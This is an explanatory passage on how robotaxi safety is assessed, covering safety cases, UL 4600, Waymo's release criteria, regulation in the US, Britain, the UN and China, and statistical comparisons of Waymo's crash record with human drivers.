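In a million miles, the cars would meet about 200 paddles. The 300 clips give 95% confidence that the car misreads fewer than 1% of paddles, so the team plans for two misreadings. With an oncoming vehicle close 10% of the time and a check that fails 5% of the time, two misreadings would lead to an expected 0.01 crashes, or 0.0005 fatal crashes if one crash in 20 is fatal. Human drivers would have about 0.01 fatal crashes of all kinds over the same distance, so this hazard alone, one of thousands on the list, would cause 5% as many fatal crashes as human drivers have in total.

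The weakest assumption is that the traffic check works just as well when the taxi has misread the paddle. Low sun that washes out the paddle's lettering could also hide an oncoming car. If the check then failed half the time, this hazard alone would equal half of the human total. The evidence in the table wouldn't show this, because the team tested the two functions separately. Before launch, the team should run a test with both the paddle and an oncoming car in the same low sun.

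Engineers call the last row safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, such as how often one type of sensor fails to detect pedestrians, from lagging ones, such as collisions. An indicator is useful only if the operator decides beforehand what value would make the operator act. If the car really misreads 1% of paddles, the chance of three or more misreadings in the first 50 is only 1.4%, so the operator could commit to keeping its cars away from roadworks if a third occurs within those 50. It would have to review every recorded encounter with a paddle to catch the misreadings that did no harm.

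### UL 4600

The main standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. According to UL, which publishes it, the standard requires a safety argument covering topics such as risk analysis, the design process and testing, but doesn't define pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that it gives criteria for assessing a safety case but doesn't prescribe the form of one. GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* reproduces text from the standard that describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

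A company could therefore follow UL 4600 and still launch a dangerous service if it set weak targets. The standard is most useful for exposing assumptions. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) lists three uses for the indicators: checking whether the car behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether data from the road look as expected. A team that had to attach an indicator to the assumption that "the traffic check works equally well after a misreading" would probably notice that it had no evidence for that assumption.

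### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company decides to launch. Its safety case, described in *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), covers three categories of hazard: the architecture (sensors, computers and the vehicle itself), driving behaviour, and operations such as remote assistance and maintenance. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before each release.

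| Group | Criterion | What Waymo evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | The causes of each hazard, their likelihood and worst plausible harm, and whether the fixes work |
| | Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much damage it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each written requirement |
| Crashes | Collision avoidance | Results against a model of an attentive driver when another road user causes a conflict |
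| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark |
| | Vulnerable road users | Combined results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | How well testing covers scenarios that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conduct in traffic | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, and cars that staff have to retrieve |
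| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, in tests and on the road |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug, rated by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Every remaining risk above "very low", with a deadline for resolving it |
| | Field safety | Problems in the running service, with the option of suspending it |

In the high-severity criterion, the rate of new scenarios serves the same purpose as the Good-Turing estimate.

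Waymo's target for impeded progress depends on how large a fleet it wants to run. Waymo published this criterion in May 2025, seven months before its cars blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut. Listing the right criterion wasn't enough, because someone also had to check what would happen if hundreds of cars reached traffic lights that were out on the same evening.

Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into one number or formally rank the criteria, although single events have blocked deployments in the past. Favarò and colleagues also leave out the targets. They argue that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness. That explains why there is no common target, but Waymo could still publish its own. Without Waymo's targets, outsiders know what the company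 measures but can't tell what result would stop a launch.

The owner of each method reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes them harder to relax after a bad result. A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

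These checks are all internal. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit of Waymo's remote assistance was external, but it covered only one programme and can't show that the whole service is safe. An auditor could test the launch process by picking several past releases and checking whether Waymo set the targets before it saw the results, which targets each release missed, and who accepted the misses.

### Four meanings of "safe enough"

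People use at least four thresholds, and a car can pass one and fail the rest. The table gives invented rates of serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles.

| People hurt | Average driver | Careful driver | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| On foot or cycling | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2.3 |

This robotaxi is safer than the average driver, with 43% fewer serious crashes. Engineers call that a positive risk balance. But the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so beating it is a low standard for a professional service.

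The robotaxi is 15% worse than a careful and competent driver. British law and the new UN regulation both refer to drivers of this kind. The standard covers conduct as well as crash rates, because a careful driver doesn't overtake on a blind bend even if the road turns out to be empty.

Another view is that a robotaxi should be several times safer than human drivers, because the estimates may be wrong and the public may accept less risk from a machine. The car in the table is only 1.7 times as safe as the average driver.

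The last threshold is that the service should pose no unreasonable risk to any group. The robotaxi does not meet it because it injures 50% more pedestrians and cyclists than the average driver does, even though it causes fewer injuries in total.

Most official texts use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk", which doesn't by itself determine whether a service is safe enough to launch. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that a developer's acceptance criteria define which risks count as unreasonable. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the EU's rules and an earlier UN regulation both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. That baseline leaves open which drivers to compare against and which injuries to count. An operator should at least use a careful driver as its benchmark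 and report pedestrian injuries separately.

### The case for launching early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made the best-known argument for a low threshold in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled US road deaths under three policies, which allowed self-driving cars onto the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They varied their assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Over about 30 years, the 10% policy saved the most lives in every case they tried, in many of them by more than half a million. Over about 15 years, it did best in nearly all cases. The stricter policies generally saved fewer lives because human drivers kept causing fatal crashes while the country waited for safer cars.

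This is a convincing argument against waiting decades for perfection, but it is much less useful for deciding on a particular launch, because nobody can measure a 10% reduction in deaths. The random variation in a count of N crashes is about √N, so N must reach 400 before a 10% difference is twice the random variation. A car 10% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 44 billion miles to have 400 fatal crashes. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 200 years. Operators can instead count less serious crashes, which are more common, but then they have to assume that deaths will fall by a similar proportion.

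Delaying one small launch also does very little harm. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 900,000 miles in three months. Human drivers would have about 0.009 fatal crashes over that distance, which is the most that even perfect robotaxis could prevent. With 20,000 cars, the figure is 1.8. An operator that finds a serious fault just before a small launch in a new city can therefore fix it first without worrying much about the lives the service could have saved in the meantime. A government that bans the whole technology for ten years has more reason to worry about those lives.

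### What a good average can hide

Koopman objects that a lower total doesn't make a service acceptable. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the legal scholar William Widen argue that safety also requires avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. The robotaxi in the table above shifts risk onto pedestrians, while its passengers get most of the benefit. Waymo's school bus violations illustrate the problem of negligent driving. They barely affect an average based on injuries, but a human driver who passed a stopped school bus couldn't excuse it by pointing to 20 years without a crash.

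Koopman's objection is most persuasive when the operator could repair the fault, or keep its cars away from schools when buses are running, but doesn't. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could reply that if a service prevents ten deaths and negligently causes one, banning it leaves nine more people dead. That reply would be strong if the only choices were to ban the service or launch it as it is, but usually the operator can also use one of these remedies.

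Favarò and colleagues call the conflict between averages and single events a false choice and use both kinds of measure. That is sensible, but it leaves open what to do when the two disagree. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes applying fixed rules first and failing any car that breaks one, without further evaluation. Only cars that pass go on to tests that weigh the likelihood and severity of failures. Under that scheme, a car that passed a stopped school bus would fail, however good its crash record.

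Fixed rules can also be too rigid. A car that may never cross the centre line will get stuck behind roadworks that block its lane. California's regulations deal with this by requiring self-driving cars to obey traffic law except where breaking it is necessary to make people safer. An operator could likewise keep a few absolute rules, such as those on school buses, red lights and moving after hitting a pedestrian, and judge everything else by risk.

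### Starting small

An operator can also reduce the risk of a launch by limiting its scope. Favarò and colleagues describe four limits that Waymo sets when it approves a release: the driving conditions it covers, how gradually it reaches the fleet, the maximum mileage, and how much of that mileage each city gets. In the paddle example, raising the mileage cap from 1 million to 10 million miles would raise the expected number of crashes from 0.01 to 0.1, even though the crash rate per mile would stay the same.

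Most companies start with a safety driver and remove that person later. When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, it instead put a monitor in the front passenger seat, an employee who could stop the car but not steer it. Stopping helps when the car misreads a paddle but may be dangerous in a fast lane. Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor in January 2026. A monitor can also get bored, as the operator in Tempe did. A good record with a monitor reflects both the car and the person, so before removing that person, the company has to estimate what would have happened without them. Waymo did this by simulating each takeover as if the driver hadn't taken over.

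Expanding city by city lets a company reuse most of its evidence and concentrate on what is different. Waymo did this when it added San Francisco's crowds to tests from suburban Arizona. But a team may look only for differences it already knows about. Supervised driving helps, but if stop paddles turn up once every 5,000 miles, 25,000 miles of driving will include only about five encounters with them.

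The car has to recognise when it has reached a limit on weather or roads. A street boundary is easy to program, but a ban on driving in heavy rain depends on a forecast, or on sensors that the rain may already be affecting, and a storm can begin in the middle of a ride. The operator therefore has to test how the car leaves its operating domain as well as how it drives inside it. The operator also needs to be able to withdraw a permission quickly. Waymo suspended freeway trips twice in 2026, the second time in November, after California barred its driverless cars from freeways.

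### California

California has the most detailed rules in the United States. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules' approval on 28 April. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to complete 50,000 test miles under a driverless testing permit, across the whole intended operating domain, before it deploys ordinary driverless cars. Expanding the domain requires another 25,000 miles of testing.

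The mileage requirement can expose a car that keeps getting stuck, but it says almost nothing about deaths. A car with 100 times the human rate of fatal crashes would still have a 95% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. Most of the weight therefore falls on the safety case. The company must describe it to the department, with evidence on malfunctions, errors by a system that is working as designed, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. The department may bring in outside experts to review it. The company must also:

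- report its crashes, hard braking and immobilised vehicles from the previous year
- certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside the approved domain
- explain what they do if they reach its edge or lose their connection
- notify local authorities of the roads, hours and starting date.

The regulations set no maximum crash rate. The company certifies that it is satisfied, from its own tests, that the cars are safe.

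Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to certify that staff answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When an official sends a message closing off an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Both rules would have mattered in San Francisco's power cut. Police can now issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

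The DMV's permit covers driving, while the California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. The DMV approved an operating domain for Waymo's cars on 21 November 2025, but Waymo still had to file with the commission.

### The US federal government

No federal agency has to approve an automated driving system before it carries passengers. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, mirrors and airbags. In its decision on Zoox, NHTSA wrote that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the driver, and that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the passage and reports that Tesla hadn't sought approval for its Cybercab and was unlikely to.

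Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicle doesn't comply with parts of eight standards. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* attaches a condition that works like a staged launch, under which the agency will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures. Oddly, this means Zoox faces closer federal supervision of its launch than a company whose equally driverless car has a steering wheel.

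NHTSA is working on performance standards. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That schedule looks optimistic, because the three-year research consortium that NHTSA announced in summer 2026, described in its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, will probably still be running when the term ends in January 2029.

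A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require a safety case. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that federal vehicle standards must be "stated in objective terms", whereas a safety case depends on judgement. The bill passed a subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). But by June, the responsible House committee had passed a separate vehicle bill without major provisions on self-driving, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

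### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply for a permit to run a driverless passenger service. For a taxi-like service, they also need consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. California's DMV rules require only that companies notify the local authorities.

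This route opened in May 2026, but nobody had used it by early September (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Uber and the British company Wayve launched instead under the ordinary rules for private hire cars, which require a driver, so their cars aren't yet robotaxis by the definition used here. Transport for London approved up to 15 of the cars for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

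A city may consider more than crashes when deciding whether to allow a launch. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses congestion, accessibility, passenger safeguarding and emergency services among the criteria for consent.

### The UN regulation and China

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require the system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible, and monitor their cars after launch. The rules contain no numerical pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, describes the safety case as central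 to the draft. The draft also requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but includes no test for this.

CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum adopted the same text under two agreements with different legal effects. Countries in the 1958 agreement, including Britain, Japan and many EU members, recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide how to put the rules into its own law. A car with UN approval would still need local permission to work as a taxi.

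The rules for countries in the 1958 agreement, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation 185, don't appear to be in force yet. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but an official of the working party behind the rules told AFP that they would take effect in January 2027. The later date is more believable, because the agreement gives governments six months to object.

China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles takes effect on 1 July 2027, so it doesn't yet bind the country's robotaxis, which run under permits. It builds on the UN rules but adds more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Wang (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that these include standardised test scenarios. Such tests are easier to enforce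 than a written argument and let regulators compare companies. But a developer can train its cars on scenarios it knows in advance, so regulators would need to vary them and keep some secret.

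## Checking the crash record against human drivers

Once a service is running, the operator can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, but the result depends heavily on which crashes are counted. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo reported 372 crashes by its driverless cars on public roads in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted only the 64 Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which made Waymo's rate 68% lower than the human one. If all 372 are counted, Waymo's rate is 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate.

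### Building a fair comparison

The two sets of records differ because companies and drivers follow different rules. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Until June 2025, they had to report these crashes however minor the damage. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it causes an injury or if the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even those crashes, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

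Waymo corrects for underreporting by raising the human figure. If police records contain only 68% of injury crashes, dividing by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true number. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS instead lowered the robotaxi figure. They read the written account of each crash and judged whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. Two of the three researchers had to agree. These judgments are subjective, but the researchers made the result more cautious by including 39 crashes marked only as "maybe" among the 64. Without those, Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate.

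The human and company crash rates must also use the same units. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but both drivers have had one. In 2022, the US had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would understate the human rate by about 40%.

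The human and self-driving crash rates also have to cover the same roads. Waymo and IIHS leave out freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Waymo then weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive, as in this invented city.

| Area | Human crashes per million miles | Share of human miles | Share of robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 6 | 20% | 70% |
| Suburbs | 2 | 80% | 30% |

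Human drivers average 2.8 crashes per million miles across this city, but they would average 4.8 if they drove where the robotaxis do. A robotaxi service with 3 crashes per million miles therefore crashes 7% more often than the citywide human average, but 38% less often than human drivers would in the same places.

Whether the benchmark is weighted matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo's weighted benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used the whole urbanised area, without weighting, and got 1.27, or 1.87 after the same correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but only 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. Weighting is the better method, because Waymo's cars concentrate in the dense parts of the city, but the 90% figure depends heavily on the weights.

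Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The cities in its record have no appreciable snow. The benchmark also describes average drivers rather than careful ones.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's staff compile the largest record, which covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes every crash in which another vehicle, person or object touched a moving or stopped Waymo, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below for the first three outcomes are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

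| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (15 against 404 expected), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 against 169 expected).

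Waymo corrects only the injury benchmark for unreported crashes, so the results for airbags and serious injuries may slightly understate its advantage. It publishes its mileage and a list of case numbers, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Waymo pools results from all its software versions, but more than half of the miles were driven after September 2025, so the record doesn't mainly reflect old software.

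### The insurers' studies

The study by Teoh and colleagues is the best outside check on Waymo's crash record. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They chose their own method but still had to rely on Waymo's mileage data and crash descriptions.

| City | Waymo crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
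|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means very little because it comes from two crashes in about 560,000 miles. That count is consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

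San Francisco's smaller gap probably has more to do with how California records human drivers' crashes. According to Waymo (2025), the state's police records systematically miss crashes that cause only property damage, which makes its drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' figures put Waymo's rate 76% below that of human drivers in San Francisco and 81% below overall. The overall figure is very close to Waymo's own 82%, even though the two methods correct for unreported crashes in opposite ways.

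Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on two further studies using insurance claims, so neither study is independent. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. The second, which NBC Bay Area describes as written by both companies, covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

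Claims partly reflect who was responsible, which the other two comparisons ignore. The second study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, because newer cars have better safety equipment. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

### Empty cars

An empty robotaxi has fewer people to injure. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 81% of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. Empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because the airbags in its own cars deployed 95% less often than the benchmark, and they fire whether or not anyone is inside.

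Empty driving also raises the number of crashes per mile a passenger travels. Waymo drives nearly half its Californian miles without a passenger. If its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, each mile they travel now takes almost two miles of driving, so 82% fewer injury crashes per mile driven becomes about 64% fewer per mile a passenger travels. The reduction would be larger for people who would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, since those also drive some miles empty.

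### How certain is 95%?

The headline figure for serious crashes depends on only three events. If such crashes happen independently at a steady rate, and the average number over this mileage is λ, the chance of exactly k crashes is given by the Poisson formula:

e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

Given three observed crashes, the 95% interval for the true average runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. These limits are the averages at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more crashes (0.6) or three or fewer (8.8). Human drivers would be expected to have 58 crashes, so the interval corresponds to 1% to 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

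This calculation treats the 58 as exact. Its random error is small because it comes from billions of miles of human driving, but the choice of weights could shift it much more. Still, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the top of the interval to match human drivers. Crashes with any injury are more numerous, so their range is narrower, a reduction of roughly 79% to 85%.

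The count of three may also rise. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report lists it as serious, and marks it "unknown" until it has that report. Waymo's figures through December 2025, 35 fewer serious crashes and a 92% reduction, also imply about three. Over the next six months the expected number rose from 38 to 58, but Waymo's count stayed the same. That could be luck, or some police reports could be late. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stationary Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's Phoenix figures imply only one serious crash, probably an earlier fatal one in the area, so the Scottsdale crash may not be counted yet.

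At least three more reports of serious injuries followed in the benchmark cities by October. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* covers a July crash in Los Angeles. The Machine Record also lists a September crash there with an SUV on the wrong side of the road and an October crash in Atlanta with a speeding car. In all four cases, another driver hit the Waymo. If the police rate all four as serious, the total would be 7 against roughly 73 expected, or 90% fewer. That would still be a very good record, but it shows why the difference between 92% and 95% means little.

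### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

The earlier estimate that a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash follows the same reasoning as *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND. If p is the death rate per mile that the fleet has to rule out, the number of miles it must drive without a death, N, comes from:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0/p

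Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than this. Measuring the fleet's rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths (1.96/√96 = 0.2), or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to the first target, but that target assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving its cars. With two fatal crashes on record, the fleet would need about 578 million miles to rule out a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 6.3 fatal crashes over that distance and have a 5% chance of two or fewer.

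The figure of 1.09 is also a poor match for Waymo's record because it counts deaths on all roads. Waymo's record counts cars involved in crashes on surface streets, including cars that somebody else hit. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. On surface streets in their four areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's cars had the same rate, they would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, and the comparison doesn't adjust for where Waymo's cars drive. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on them.

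### The three fatal crashes

At least three fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists its car as stopped.

The second was in Tempe on 14 September 2025. According to another Waymo report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the company's car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The report gives the car's speed as 8 mph. Seconds later, the driver of a Chevrolet Camaro struck the 18-year-old motorcyclist and left the scene, according to Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025).

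The third was in Dallas in August 2026. A vehicle hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, police told FOX 4 (*Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*). Waymo said its car had detected him about 150 feet ahead and slowed from 24 to 5 mph before he struck its left rear side (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). In the similar San Francisco crash of 2023, Cruise's car failed to slow early for someone in the opposite lane. The Dallas death isn't in Waymo's benchmark record because it happened after June and Dallas isn't one of the five areas covered.

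None of these crashes involved a Waymo driving into the person who died. Tempe is the least clear case, because a car that slows down can contribute to a crash behind it, and Waymo provided the description of how its car slowed.

Waymo's percentages by city imply that two of its three serious crashes were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area. These were probably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe and a crash in November 2023. In the November crash, a driver fleeing the California Highway Patrol ran a red light, hit a Waymo and another car, and then struck two pedestrians, according to The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*. If so, another road user started all three crashes.

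### Who hit whom

A larger sample shows much the same pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, something hit a stationary Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, something hit a moving one. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in the other four the blame was mixed or unclear. The collision with the child in Santa Monica was the only crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly share the blame.

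Waymo wrote these crash descriptions itself, and a car that is hit from behind can still be at fault. In one crash, the Waymo had stopped because it detected an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. If Waymos often braked needlessly, they should get hit from behind more often than other cars. Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit from behind 40% less often, although the margin of error runs from 65% less to 3% more. Hesitant driving probably causes some of these crashes, but not enough to cancel the safety benefit.

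Understanding AI concludes that most of Waymo's likely mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Cruise's crash had shown the danger of moving with a person under the car, but in this case the car should have moved, and a remote assistant who understood the scene could have moved it off him much sooner. His foot wasn't broken, and the statistics count the incident the same as any other injury crash.

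### What the crash record leaves out

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. After more than two minutes, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

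This crash doesn't count in Waymo's comparison because the benchmarks cover only surface streets and Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. The second rule is statistically fair, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. But it removes the kind of crash that a badly placed stop is likely to cause, and Waymo's cars seem weakest at stopping. Operators should list their no-contact crashes separately, even though no human benchmark exists for them.

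The crash record also leaves out illegal driving that doesn't cause a crash. A dashcam recorded a Waymo entering a busy Dallas junction against a red light, and the other drivers avoided it, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo reported no collisions from its school bus violations. Police records can't show how often people do the same things without crashing. A city could find out by putting cameras at a sample of junctions and counting violations by self-driving taxis and human drivers.

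A robotaxi that blocks a street can harm people without a collision. In March 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a rider blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). A police officer had to speak to the company through the car, which took at least a minute to drive away. A death caused by a late ambulance doesn't appear in any crash rate.

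The hardest gap to fill in the crash record is the risk of rare disasters. The Poisson interval assumes that crashes are independent, but cars with the same software can fail together. Suppose a faulty update caused 20 serious crashes in one night. Waymo's total would rise from 3 to 23, which is still 60% below the 58 expected from human drivers, even though the service would have been unsafe that week. The existing record can't be used to estimate how likely such a night is, because each software update could introduce a shared fault and the record covers relatively few updates, despite its many millions of miles.

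### What other companies disclose

Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, so Waymo is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. The table covers crashes reported from August 2025 to mid-March 2026, which Understanding AI reviewed.

| Company | Mileage | Crash information |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driverless miles by city | Descriptions of each crash, and a case list |
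| Tesla | Totals that may mix supervised and driverless miles | No injury crashes reported; almost all details redacted, including what happened |
| Zoox | A running total | Five injury crashes, some with a safety driver on board, with descriptions |
| Baidu | A total of over 118 million driverless miles by February 2026 | China's government publishes no crash data |

Tesla's seemingly perfect record in this table shows very little. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none in the following months, but nobody can say whether the later record is good without knowing how far its cars drove. Zoox looks worse partly because it discloses more. In China, censors take down posts from the public about self-driving cars crashing or having problems, Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI. Baidu's mileage therefore shows that the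 company has experience, but not how safe its cars are.

Tesla could make a convincing case about injuries with far fewer miles than Waymo has driven. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 920,000 driverless miles there without an injury crash would show, at 95% confidence, that Tesla's cars do better. Tesla would have to publish its miles by city, separate those driven with an employee on board, and stop redacting its crash descriptions.

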